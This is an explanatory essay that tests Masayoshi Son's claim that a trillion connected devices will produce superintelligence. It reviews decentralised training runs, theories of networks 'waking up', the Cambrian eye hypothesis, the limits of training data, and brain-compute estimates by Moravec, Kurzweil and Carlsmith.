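The worked example also assumes that the machines exchange everything at every step, which isn't necessary. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues had eight workers each train their own copy of the model alone for many steps, then send only the total change. The resulting model was as good as one from fully synchronised training, with 500 times less communication. Ideally, each worker is a group of chips in one place with fast links between them, as *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains, so DiLoCo mainly reduces communication between clusters.

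Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. The run connected as many as 14 sites over the internet, with 112 H100 chips in total, and the sites exchanged their changes to the model every 100 steps. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTELLECT-1 alternated between about 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of exchanging data, so its chips were computing about 82% of the time.

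Their own model, Covenant-72B, is seven times larger and lost much less time to exchanging data. Each participant trains alone for 30 steps and then sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded to 2 bits each. It adds what it left out to the next round, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets sent. The method sends over 146 times less data than a full exchange at 4 bytes per parameter. For the 100-billion-parameter example, a home uplink would need about 18 minutes every 30 steps, compared with 22 hours every step for the standard method. Covenant-72B's participants had faster connections and spent 70 seconds exchanging data for every 20 minutes of computing.

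The resulting model, Covenant-72B, was reasonably good by the standards of 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on several other tests, such as choosing the likely continuation of a passage (84.3% against 80.6%). *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024 but might find a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

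Anyone with at least eight B200s, which are high-end Nvidia data-centre chips, could join the run without permission. An average of 16.9 participants contributed at a time, or roughly 135 chips if each used the minimum of eight. The run shows that a few small clusters can train a model together over ordinary internet links, but not that millions of household devices could do the same.

It also isn't clear that the method would work with far more participants. Epoch AI points out that going from one worker to eight reduces performance as much as losing a third of the training compute, and estimates that 10,000 workers would need six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result. Extending the same rule to five billion phones, far beyond anything researchers have tested, gives about 80 times as much compute.

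Large cloud companies can use these methods to link several of their own clusters, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes from community projects. Douillard, Rush and colleagues worked on this kind of training at Google in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way across four US regions matched the quality of training in one data centre with 236 times less bandwidth. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, at least a hundred times the home uplink in the example. Companies are interested mainly because several sites can draw on several power supplies. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build bigger single sites first.

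### Splitting the model between machines

In both INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, every participant had to hold the whole model. Cruz argues in *Orion-100B* that this requirement excludes almost everyone, because eight B200 GPUs cost about $50 an hour to rent. The alternative is to give each machine a few of the model's layers. Each machine takes the output of the one before it, does its part of the calculation and passes the result on.

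Pluralis, an AI company, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters in this way over 40 days in May and June 2026. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages and compressed the traffic between them about a hundredfold. Several machines held copies of each stage and kept the copies roughly in sync by averaging a random 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, in the background. The network kept running as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and it achieved 63% of the efficiency of a cluster of H100s.

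Of these examples, this run came closest to pooling people's own hardware. It drew on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, but the organisers admitted only about 60 at a time, alongside 44 machines of their own. A contributor needed 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits a second. Over the 40 days, the whole network averaged 8.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is the advertised speed of nine H100s, or perhaps what twenty or thirty deliver in practice. In an earlier run, Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model.

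Larger models should suit this approach better. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computing within each stage, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. Cruz reports a first test at 100 billion parameters, on 48 A100s (an older Nvidia data-centre chip) in five US data centres. The model trained about 65% as fast as it would have on chips in one place. But his company, Macrocosmos, stopped the test after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so it tested the network but provides little evidence about the quality of a finished model. At the average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, reaching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken nearly four years.

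The compute figures for Covenant-72B and Orion-100B in this table come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Machines at one time | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites, 112 H100s | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 17 participants, at least eight B200s each | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
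| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | About 60 contributors and 44 company machines | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 48 A100s | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 |

### How far training over the internet can go

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that slow connections probably won't prevent much larger training runs over the internet. It expects the main limit to be how much computing power these projects can attract. The largest such runs by then had used about a thousandth as much computing power as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Their computing power had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years.

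Epoch AI thinks today's projects are unlikely to catch up this decade. It estimates that they could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, based on Folding@home and on Bitcoin, whose network of specialised computers it values at about $30 billion. The 2026 runs in the table fit this view, since the largest by compute, Covenant-72B, used no more compute than the largest runs Epoch AI had already counted.

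Very little of this potential growth would come from connected devices in Son's sense. The spare capacity that Epoch AI considers is mostly data-centre chips, and even the volunteers' machines in the Pluralis run were powerful desktop computers or servers. Research on smaller devices is at an earlier stage. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of training outside data centres, finds that most existing systems deal with only one of the problems, such as dividing up the data or the model. Phones may well become useful for running finished models. Markus Levin, co-founder of the network company XYO, told Comben that decentralised networks may be better suited to collecting and checking real-world data than to running AI.

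### Could a network become intelligent by itself?

So far, engineers have decided what the pooled machines should compute. Some writers have suggested that a large enough network could become intelligent without anyone designing it to. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the best-known version of this claim. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. One was that large computer networks "(and their associated users)" might "wake up". He added that if networking spread into "ubiquitous embedded systems", it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened".

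This closely resembles Son's trillion devices, but Vinge was describing how the event might look to people at the time, and he didn't explain how the chips in everyday objects would produce intelligence. He did describe a mechanism that depends on people, in which better networks help them find information and work together, so a group with good tools can solve problems that its members couldn't solve separately. His example was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, where administrators pooled their knowledge to keep computer systems running. He thought the internet, as a combination of people and machines, might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

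Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. Engineers would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complex hardware, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful machines but "nothing would ever 'wake up'". AI hardware clearly hasn't levelled off. This removes one sign that he was wrong, but fast chips are just as compatible with a network that never wakes up. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast has a few years left.

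Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has worked since the 1990s on a more detailed proposal called the global brain. He treats people, computers and the links between them as a nervous system for the planet. In his model, the web can learn from its users by strengthening the links they often follow and letting the others fade, much as connections between neurons grow stronger with use. This gives the network a rule for changing with experience, which Son's pool of chips lacks. A thermostat doesn't change when it reports the temperature to a server, however many other thermostats do the same. Training works because each machine's errors change the parameters, and connecting devices doesn't create an equivalent process.

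In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses networks and organisations as one of several possible routes to superintelligence. He mostly has in mind a collective superintelligence, a system of many minds that together far outperform any single one. He thinks such systems do best on problems that people can divide into parts and check separately, which is also why Folding@home worked. He acknowledges the objection that it would be incredible for the internet to become a unified mind by accident, since machine intelligence is hard enough to build deliberately. He finds it more plausible that many people would improve the internet's search methods, software agents and protocols over many years, until one last improvement completed an intelligent system. But he points out that this would hardly differ from people building AI.

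Evidence for any of these proposals would have to distinguish the network's ability from that of its parts. One could give a network new problems from many fields and compare its answers with those of its best human member and its best AI model, each working alone. For Heylighen's version, the network should also improve with use while its members stay the same. A test of whether the machines themselves had awakened would also have to exclude human help. If the ability disappeared when someone switched off a single AI model, it would have come from that model and whoever trained it.

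## Do more sensors and more data produce intelligence?

The chips in connected devices can contribute little to training a large model, but the devices could still supply the training data. Son's third premise is that enough sensing leads to intelligence, and his evidence comes from evolution. According to The Next Platform (2016), he said at Arm's 2016 developer conference that the trilobite's simple eye let it find prey and escape predators, which put it far ahead of other animals.

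### Did eyes cause the Cambrian explosion?

Son's story resembles a scientific hypothesis. In a 2003 book, the zoologist Andrew Parker proposed that vision triggered the Cambrian explosion. According to *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period*, he thought that image-forming eyes appeared in many animal groups at almost the same time, and that this led directly to the diversification of animals.

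Some of the evidence fits Parker's idea. *Molecular palaeontology illuminates the evolution of ecdysozoan vision* points out that trilobites and other Cambrian animals had complex eyes, and that some had structural colours, so vision probably played some part. In *On the origins of arrestin and rhodopsin*, Alvarez (2008) found genes for light-sensitive proteins in the group that includes jellyfish but not in sponges, and thought this gave the idea some support.

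Palaeontologists have several other explanations for the Cambrian explosion. One is a rise in oxygen, though *Low oxygen but dynamic marine redox conditions permitted the Cambrian Radiation* argues that oxygen better explains how existing groups spread than how new ones arose. *Did homeobox gene duplications contribute to the Cambrian explosion?* cites a review that found a single cause unlikely. The review describes a chain of changes in which rising seas created shallow habitats, erosion released calcium and phosphate, and animals began to build hard parts from the calcium. Animals also needed genes that could build complex bodies, and *At the Origin of Animals* notes that many of these genes are much older than biologists had expected.

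Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution*, tested several explanations with data on 2,232 traits across 65 groups of animals. They estimated how fast the traits changed along each branch of the family tree and found the highest rates, roughly ten times the background level, in the late Ediacaran (the period before the Cambrian) and the earliest Cambrian. They conclude that there was no specifically Cambrian burst in the rate of evolution.

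Guo and colleagues also sorted the traits by function and found that traits of development and reproduction sped up first. The 299 traits of nervous systems and sense organs were perhaps the worst match for the fossil evidence, with high rates on only a few short branches, where the estimates are uncertain. The paper gives inconsistent dates for when these traits peaked, ranging from the middle Ediacaran to the early Cambrian. An earlier study they cite found that trilobites were already evolving at close to a normal rate by 521 million years ago, about when their first fossils appear.

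None of this refutes Parker's hypothesis, since eyes could have evolved first and had their main effect on how animals live later. But the hypothesis concerns the variety of animals, and Son's argument depends on eyes explaining the brain.

Eyes are a poor explanation for the brain because they were useful only to animals that could act on what they saw. *The social origins of consciousness* gives a common account in which muscles allowed larger and faster animals, neurons evolved to coordinate the muscles and link them to the senses, and image-forming eyes appeared at about the same time. Fast movement and long-range senses made hunting possible, and predators and prey then drove each other's evolution. Natural selection favoured the combination of eyes, nerves and muscles. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses but no central brain, so good eyes don't always lead to one.

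A thermostat's readings undergo no such selection. The thermostat keeps reporting, and the manufacturer keeps selling it, even if nobody learns anything from the readings. The closest equivalent of selection in AI is training, which engineers have to set up whether they have ten sensors or a trillion.

Most of Son's sensors aren't much like eyes either. SoftBank illustrated its trillion devices with ten types of sensor, including ones for temperature, smoke, position and magnetic fields, but no camera. The most eye-like is a light meter, which is closer to the "eye" of larval amphioxus, a small fish-like animal. That eye has a few dozen cells that distinguish light from shadow but can't form an image.

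### What AI systems learn from

Developers train today's leading AI models mainly on things people have written. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on two recent models, gives an unusually exact list of their 805 billion tokens of training data. Web text, books, scientific articles and code made up 69%. Another 26% gave more weight to mathematics, science and software engineering, and the last 5% included formal proofs and competition problems. The list contains no sensor readings. Many larger models also learn from images, and video generators learn from video.

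Text is useful for training a model because predicting it is hard but possible. A model needs some arithmetic to predict what follows "the square root of 144 is", and it has to keep track of what the earlier lines of a program do to predict the next one. But it can usually predict a thermostat's next reading by repeating the last one. A model learns from data only while it makes errors that it can reduce. It soon makes almost no errors on steady readings, and it can't reduce its errors on pure noise.

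After this first stage, developers add data about which outputs are good. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the ones people prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers, so developers can train the model on far more problems than people could mark.

SoftBank's own evidence for AI progress came from the same sorts of data, not from connected devices. Its 2016 slides took recognition scores from Microsoft, IBM and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had labelled. They also cited AlphaGo, Google's Go program, which learned from records of human games and from playing against itself.

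### How much the devices would add

SoftBank forecast that traffic between machines would reach 2.3 zettabytes a month in 2035 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). That is 8.4 gigabytes a month for each of the 275 billion devices it forecast, or eight times what a connected car uses in Telia's figures and 840 times what a smart meter uses. Cheap sensors produce far less, so most of the traffic would have to be video. About 7 billion cameras, each sending 1 megabit a second around the clock, would account for all of it.

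The volume of machine traffic is enormous compared with text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and several universities, estimates in its 2024 update that the web pages search engines can find contain about 510 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes a token, that is 2 petabytes, or two million gigabytes. SoftBank's forecast for a single month is a million times larger, and its figure for 2015, 1 exabyte a month, was already about 500 times larger. If the amount of data were what mattered, machine traffic should have produced intelligence well before text did.

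Much of the traffic would contain little that is new. A thermostat that reports the temperature in 2 bytes every minute sends about a megabyte a year, so 21 billion of them would send 22 petabytes a year, eleven times the text on the indexed web. But each reading is nearly the same as the one before, and ten thousand thermostats in one city mostly record the same cold night. A program could compress all this to a small fraction of its size because most of it is predictable.

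Video is richer, but most fixed cameras record an empty corridor or the same stretch of road. Someone would have to choose the useful parts, because training on everything would take too much compute, and adding cameras would only increase the amount of unused video. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) treat a second of video as roughly 30 tokens of text. At that rate, 7 billion cameras would produce 5.4 × 10^17 tokens a month. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on those tokens once would take 3.3 × 10^29 FLOP, more than six times what they expect the largest training run to use in 2028.

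Developers also couldn't obtain most of this data, because it belongs to households and companies. SoftBank itself called security "the most important key to IoT". Villalobos and colleagues estimate that messaging apps hold about a quadrillion (10^15) tokens of private messages, but doubt that developers will use them at scale, because of privacy law and because rival companies control them. Recordings from inside people's homes would raise the same problems.

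These objections reduce the amount of useful data but don't eliminate it. If only one byte in a million were new, varied and available, the data SoftBank forecasts would still include as many useful bytes every month as all the text on the indexed web. But it matters more whether AI developers need this data.

### How much text is left

Developers of language models may soon need training data beyond the text on the web. Villalobos and colleagues started from about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of text each. They assumed that only 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text is good enough for training, then adjusted for models being able to train usefully on the same text several times. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

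The largest training datasets have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. At that growth rate, the largest datasets would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens about three and a half years later, close to the central estimate of 2028 for when developers will use it up. Villalobos and colleagues give an 80% chance that this will happen between 2026 and 2032. It could happen sooner if developers keep training fairly small models on very large amounts of text so that the models are cheaper to run.

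Their record is a reason for some caution. In 2022 they predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, but they moved the date back after other researchers found that carefully filtered web text works as well as books and papers, and that repeating it in training does little harm. Such forecasts are now harder for outsiders to check because the companies with the largest models have stopped publishing the size of their datasets, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. The report adds that some leading researchers believe the best text has already run out.

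Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on fixed amounts of text and found that having too little text hurt the larger models more. They reduced the harm by also training the models on copies of the text with some tokens hidden at random, so that the models couldn't simply memorise it. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, which is a modest gain. The models were also tiny by current standards.

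Another method adds written-out reasoning to existing documents. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) compared two models with 8 billion parameters each, both trained for 40 billion tokens from the same 10 billion tokens of documents. One model trained on the documents four times. The other trained on them once, with a chain of reasoning added to each document. The first model's improvement slowed or stopped as it ran out of new text, while the second kept improving, especially in mathematics.

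AI-generated text cannot yet fully replace human writing as training data. Stanford HAI finds that mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster in some cases, but doesn't produce a better model. It is more optimistic about selecting better data. Its example is OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests even though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. Stanford HAI credits this to removing duplicates and poor data, though the later stages of training probably helped too.

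A shortage of text is therefore a better reason to collect sensor data than any argument in SoftBank's slides, but it is still a fairly weak one so far because developers haven't exhausted cheaper options.

### The case for learning from the senses

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, makes a stronger argument by comparing what a young child sees with what a language model reads. He concludes that text contains too little information to produce human-like intelligence.

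By a rough estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about twice as much data through sight alone as Llama 3 was trained on. The child has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and if each fibre carries one byte a second, the two eyes send 2 megabytes a second to the brain, or about 115 terabytes over four years. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens amount to about 60 terabytes of text, which would take a person many thousands of years to read.

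The result depends heavily on the units. If each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, the child has taken in 19 times as much data as the model. If a second of vision counts as 30 tokens, as in Villalobos and colleagues' conversion for video, the child has seen 1.7 billion tokens and the model has read nearly 9,000 times as many. Bytes overstate what the child learns because one moment looks much like the next, but the token conversion may understate it because it reduces a whole scene to a couple of dozen words. People born blind develop normal intelligence, so a large volume of visual data can't be essential.

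LeCun still has a point that text leaves out some everyday physical knowledge. Few people write down how a cup tips over or how hard to grip an egg, because everyone already knows. A language model will learn such things badly, however much text it is trained on.

However, his comparison counts against Son's argument. One good video camera produces 2 megabytes a second. If sensory data alone were enough, a single camera running during a child's waking hours would collect enough in four years, and nobody would need a trillion devices. Unlike the camera, a child also reaches for a cup, knocks it over and sees what happens, so its data include the results of its own actions.

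In a 2025 essay, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems can't go far beyond human knowledge by imitating human data, and should learn mainly from their own experience of acting and seeing the results. Because of the data shortage, Villalobos and colleagues also think that models will probably need to learn from observation and real-world experiments to surpass what people know about the world.

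The best evidence for learning from experience comes from systems with no physical sensors. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned to play board games by playing against itself. AlphaGeometry learned from its own attempts at geometry problems. Both worked because a program could tell a win from a loss or a valid proof from a mistake. The main question is how well this carries over to fields where results can't be checked so quickly, which includes most of the physical world. For example, a robot learning to handle a cup has to wait to see whether the cup falls, and if it does, someone has to pick it up before the next attempt.

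### Sensors or interaction?

Models trained mainly on text and code have already advanced much further than Son's theory implies. For example, they write most of the new code at Anthropic, and they reached that level without a network of household sensors. Their weaknesses are roughly the ones LeCun would expect. Stanford HAI reports that robots still struggle in places not set up for them, such as ordinary homes. It also finds that some video models are beginning to learn how the physical world works, which suggests that recorded images can partly correct this weakness.

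Self-driving cars are the main exception among physical machines. Stanford HAI says they now operate on a mass scale with promising early safety records. They are also the closest to a success for Son's idea, since they are connected devices full of sensors. But a car also acts on its readings by braking or turning, and its recordings show what happened next, so engineers can find the mistakes and train the system to avoid them.

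More sensors help a great deal once a system can act and learn from the outcome. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once in 10 million kilometres of driving. A thousand cars that each drive 50 kilometres a day will meet it about once in 200 days, and a million cars will meet it about five times a day. But more sensors don't create the ability to act and learn, and most of the devices in current forecasts, such as shelf labels and lamps, take no actions whose results could teach a model much.

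## Does matching the brain's hardware mean matching its intelligence?

Son's other argument compares the number of transistors on a chip with the number of neurons in a brain. Fortune reported that he called the transistors the chip's "brain cells". By his figures, the transistor count would pass the neuron count in 2018, at 30 billion, and reach 3 quadrillion (3 × 10^15) by 2040.

### Transistors on real chips

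SoftBank's 2015 slide started from 3 billion transistors in 2010, which was about right for the largest processors of that year. Nvidia's largest graphics processor had 21 billion in 2018 (the V100) and 54 billion in 2020 (the A100), so these chips passed Son's threshold roughly two years late. They did not pass the usual estimate of 86 billion neurons until 2024. The H100 of 2022 fell just short with 80 billion transistors, and the B200 of 2024, which joins two pieces of silicon in one package, has 208 billion.

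Transistors per chip grew from 3 billion to 208 billion in fourteen years, doubling about every 27 months. To reach SoftBank's forecast of 3 quadrillion by 2040, the count would have to double every 14 months from 2024 on. At the actual pace, a chip in 2040 would have about 26 trillion transistors, less than 1% of the forecast.

Cerebras makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. Its first, in 2019, had 1.2 trillion transistors, and its 2024 version has 4 trillion. Starting from 4 trillion, the transistor count would have to double only every 20 months to meet SoftBank's forecast. But a chip that fills its wafer can't get bigger, so adding transistors will require shrinking or stacking them.

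These chips also use too much power to run in a shoe. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a small electric heater, while a brain runs on about 20.

A high transistor count doesn't make a chip intelligent. Ordinary computer memory uses one transistor to store each bit, so 16 gigabytes contain about 137 billion transistors. By Son's measure, the memory in a cheap laptop is already ahead of the human brain.

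### Why a transistor isn't a neuron

A neuron receives signals through thousands of synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another, while a transistor in a processor is wired to only a handful of others. Carlsmith (2020) estimates in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* that the brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. Each synapse has its own strength, which changes as the animal learns. The closest equivalent in an AI model is a parameter, which takes many transistors to store and many more to use.

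Son was right that a neuron either fires or doesn't, but before it fires, it combines inputs of different strengths that arrive at different times along its branches, called dendrites. Some dendrites also do calculations of their own. Kurzweil (2005) points out in *The Singularity Is Near* that a digital circuit needs thousands of transistors just to multiply two numbers.

A processor's transistors can switch more than a billion times a second, while Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds. Son's count leaves out this difference in speed, which understates the chip's power relative to the brain. It also leaves out the neuron's connections, which overstates it, so we can't tell from the count alone whether 2018 was too early or too late.

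In 2021 the neuroscientists David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how complicated a single neuron is by training artificial neural networks to imitate one. They used a detailed computer simulation of a cell from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A network needed five to eight layers of artificial neurons to predict the simulated cell's firing well at millisecond precision. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Much of the complexity therefore comes from how synapses work together on the dendrites.

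Carlsmith notes that the 2020 preprint version of such a model could suggest that the whole brain needs about 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^10 per neuron. An H100, which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, could then imitate 100,000 neurons, about as many as a housefly has. The real requirement is probably lower, since a smaller network might imitate a cell just as well, and much of what the cell does may not matter to what the brain does.

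Neuron counts don't rank animals by intelligence, so there is little reason to expect them to rank chips. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion, against about 16 billion in a person's. Counting only cortical neurons puts people ahead of elephants but behind the long-finned pilot whale, which has an estimated 37 billion. Intelligence clearly depends on how neurons are arranged and used as well as on how many there are.

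### What an IQ of 10,000 would mean

Son's figure of 10,000 has no defined meaning, because an IQ score is a rank among people. A score of 130, for example, means someone did better than about 98% of people.

An IQ scale based on ranking people stops at about 195, the score the best of 8 billion people would get. Leonardo's 205 would make him one in 780 billion, which is several times the number of humans who have ever lived. He also never took an IQ test, since he died nearly four centuries before the first one. If a machine beat everyone at every question, it would rank first, but the ranking wouldn't show whether it was slightly or vastly better than the best person. A score of 200 also doesn't mean twice the intelligence of 100, because the scale has no natural zero.

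An older definition of IQ, which divides a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplies by 100, doesn't help explain what an IQ of 10,000 would mean. A ten-year-old with that score would have to perform like an average thousand-year-old, and no one lives that long.

Son's IQ figure of 10,000 doesn't follow from his transistor forecast, although Futurism reported that he got it by comparing transistors with neurons. In his comparison, a chip in 2040 has 100,000 times as many transistors as a human brain has neurons. If IQ rose in proportion from the human average of 100, the chip would score 10 million. Getting 10,000 requires some other rule for converting transistors into IQ points.

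### Counting operations instead of parts

Operations per second are a better basis for comparison, because they take account of both speed and connections. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early estimate. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do some of the same work:

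1. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes a billion (10^9) instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14.

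Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power for chess. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to such an unnatural task. This is a weak check because nobody had measured what share of his brain Kasparov was using.

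The third step is the weakest. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised his estimate tenfold. The first step is also doubtful. Carlsmith points out that besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can anticipate motion, signal that something expected is missing and adapt to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina, though Carlsmith is very unsure of this.

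Kurzweil adds two more similar estimates. Lloyd Watts, who builds computer models of hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10^11 calculations a second. The regions that do this contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which suggests 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons from the cerebellum needed 10^8 calculations a second, which scales up to 10^15 for the whole brain. Kurzweil took the agreement between the estimates as a sign that the method works, and used 10^16 to be safe. But all three estimates depend on the best-understood regions being typical of the rest of the brain.

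Kurzweil estimates that simulating every synapse in the brain would take 10^19 calculations per second. He multiplies 10^14 synapses by 200 signals a second and 1,000 calculations per signal. The 200 is a maximum, because a synapse needs five milliseconds to reset after each signal. Using the average firing rates Carlsmith considers likely, the same method gives only about 10^16 to 10^17 calculations per second.

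Carlsmith made his own estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He gives most weight to a calculation based on how neurons signal to each other:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, argues that this range would also cover learning, which mostly happens more slowly than signalling, and that the brain's other chemical and electrical signals wouldn't add much. He concludes that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

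Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computing power. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do the equivalent of more than that many FLOP a second. Carlsmith finds arguments of this type persuasive but not conclusive.

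The last column of the table shows how many H100s would reach each figure, at 10^15 operations a second each.

| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by size | 10^14 | 0.1 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Several brain regions, rounded up | 10^16 | 10 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Every synapse in detail | 10^19 | 10,000 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals between neurons, best guess | 10^15 | 1 |
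| Carlsmith, 2020 | Less than a 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 1 million |

Existing computers meet nearly all of these estimates. A single H100 reaches Carlsmith's best guess, and Colossus, at an advertised 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in March 2025, exceeded Kurzweil's figure for a detailed simulation. Only the estimate in the last row is higher than Colossus's advertised speed, and the 15 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by January 2026 would together provide fifteen times that estimate. At one H100 per brain, those chips would equal the computing power of 15 million human brains.

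### What the operations leave out

The chips plainly haven't supplied the equivalent of fifteen million extra people, which would be a large country's workforce. Part of the reason is that a brain needs memory as well as speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding a brain would take 1,250 of them, even though a tenth of one would be fast enough to run it. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich in which storing the strengths of the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so the program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

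The larger problem is software. Carlsmith compares his task to studying a steel bridge to find out how many bricks would be enough to build another one. Someone could get the number right and still not know how to build a bridge with bricks. All his estimates are conditional on having the right program, which he says "may be very hard to create".

Developers create current AI models by training them, which takes far more compute than running them. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A computer fast enough to run a human-level model could therefore be far too slow to train one.

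### What happened to the forecasts

Moravec predicted that computers with the brain's power would cost $1,000 in the 2020s. He was right by his own estimate of that power, since a $1,000 graphics card of 2025 performs more than 10^14 low-precision operations a second. He also expected the largest supercomputers to exceed that power within a decade, and IBM's Roadrunner reached 10^15 operations a second in 2008.

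Moravec was less successful at predicting what the computers would do. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he wrote that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power", and he expected humanlike robots to become possible once the hardware was cheap. Stanford HAI found that robots still struggle in ordinary homes. He also assumed that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. But a trained model can be copied, so a company can spend far more than that on training and spread the cost over millions of users. Moravec described this himself in the same article, where he imagined big computers at the factory learning from large training sets and the results being copied into many smaller machines.

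Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations a second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. But his forecast that a $1,000 personal computer would match that speed by around 2020 was much too early. At the prices Carlsmith gives for that year, a V100 GPU provided about 10^13 calculations a second per $1,000. Gaming cards were better value but still provided only about a hundredth of the forecast speed for $1,000.

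Kurzweil started from a projection of 2025 and brought it forward to 2020 with two shortcuts. The first was chips specialised for repetitive calculations, which the AI industry adopted. The second was the idle capacity of computers on the internet. He estimated that at least 99% of their total capacity was idle, and thought that using it could improve value for money by another factor of a hundred or a thousand. This is similar to Son's pooling idea, and slow connections limit both.

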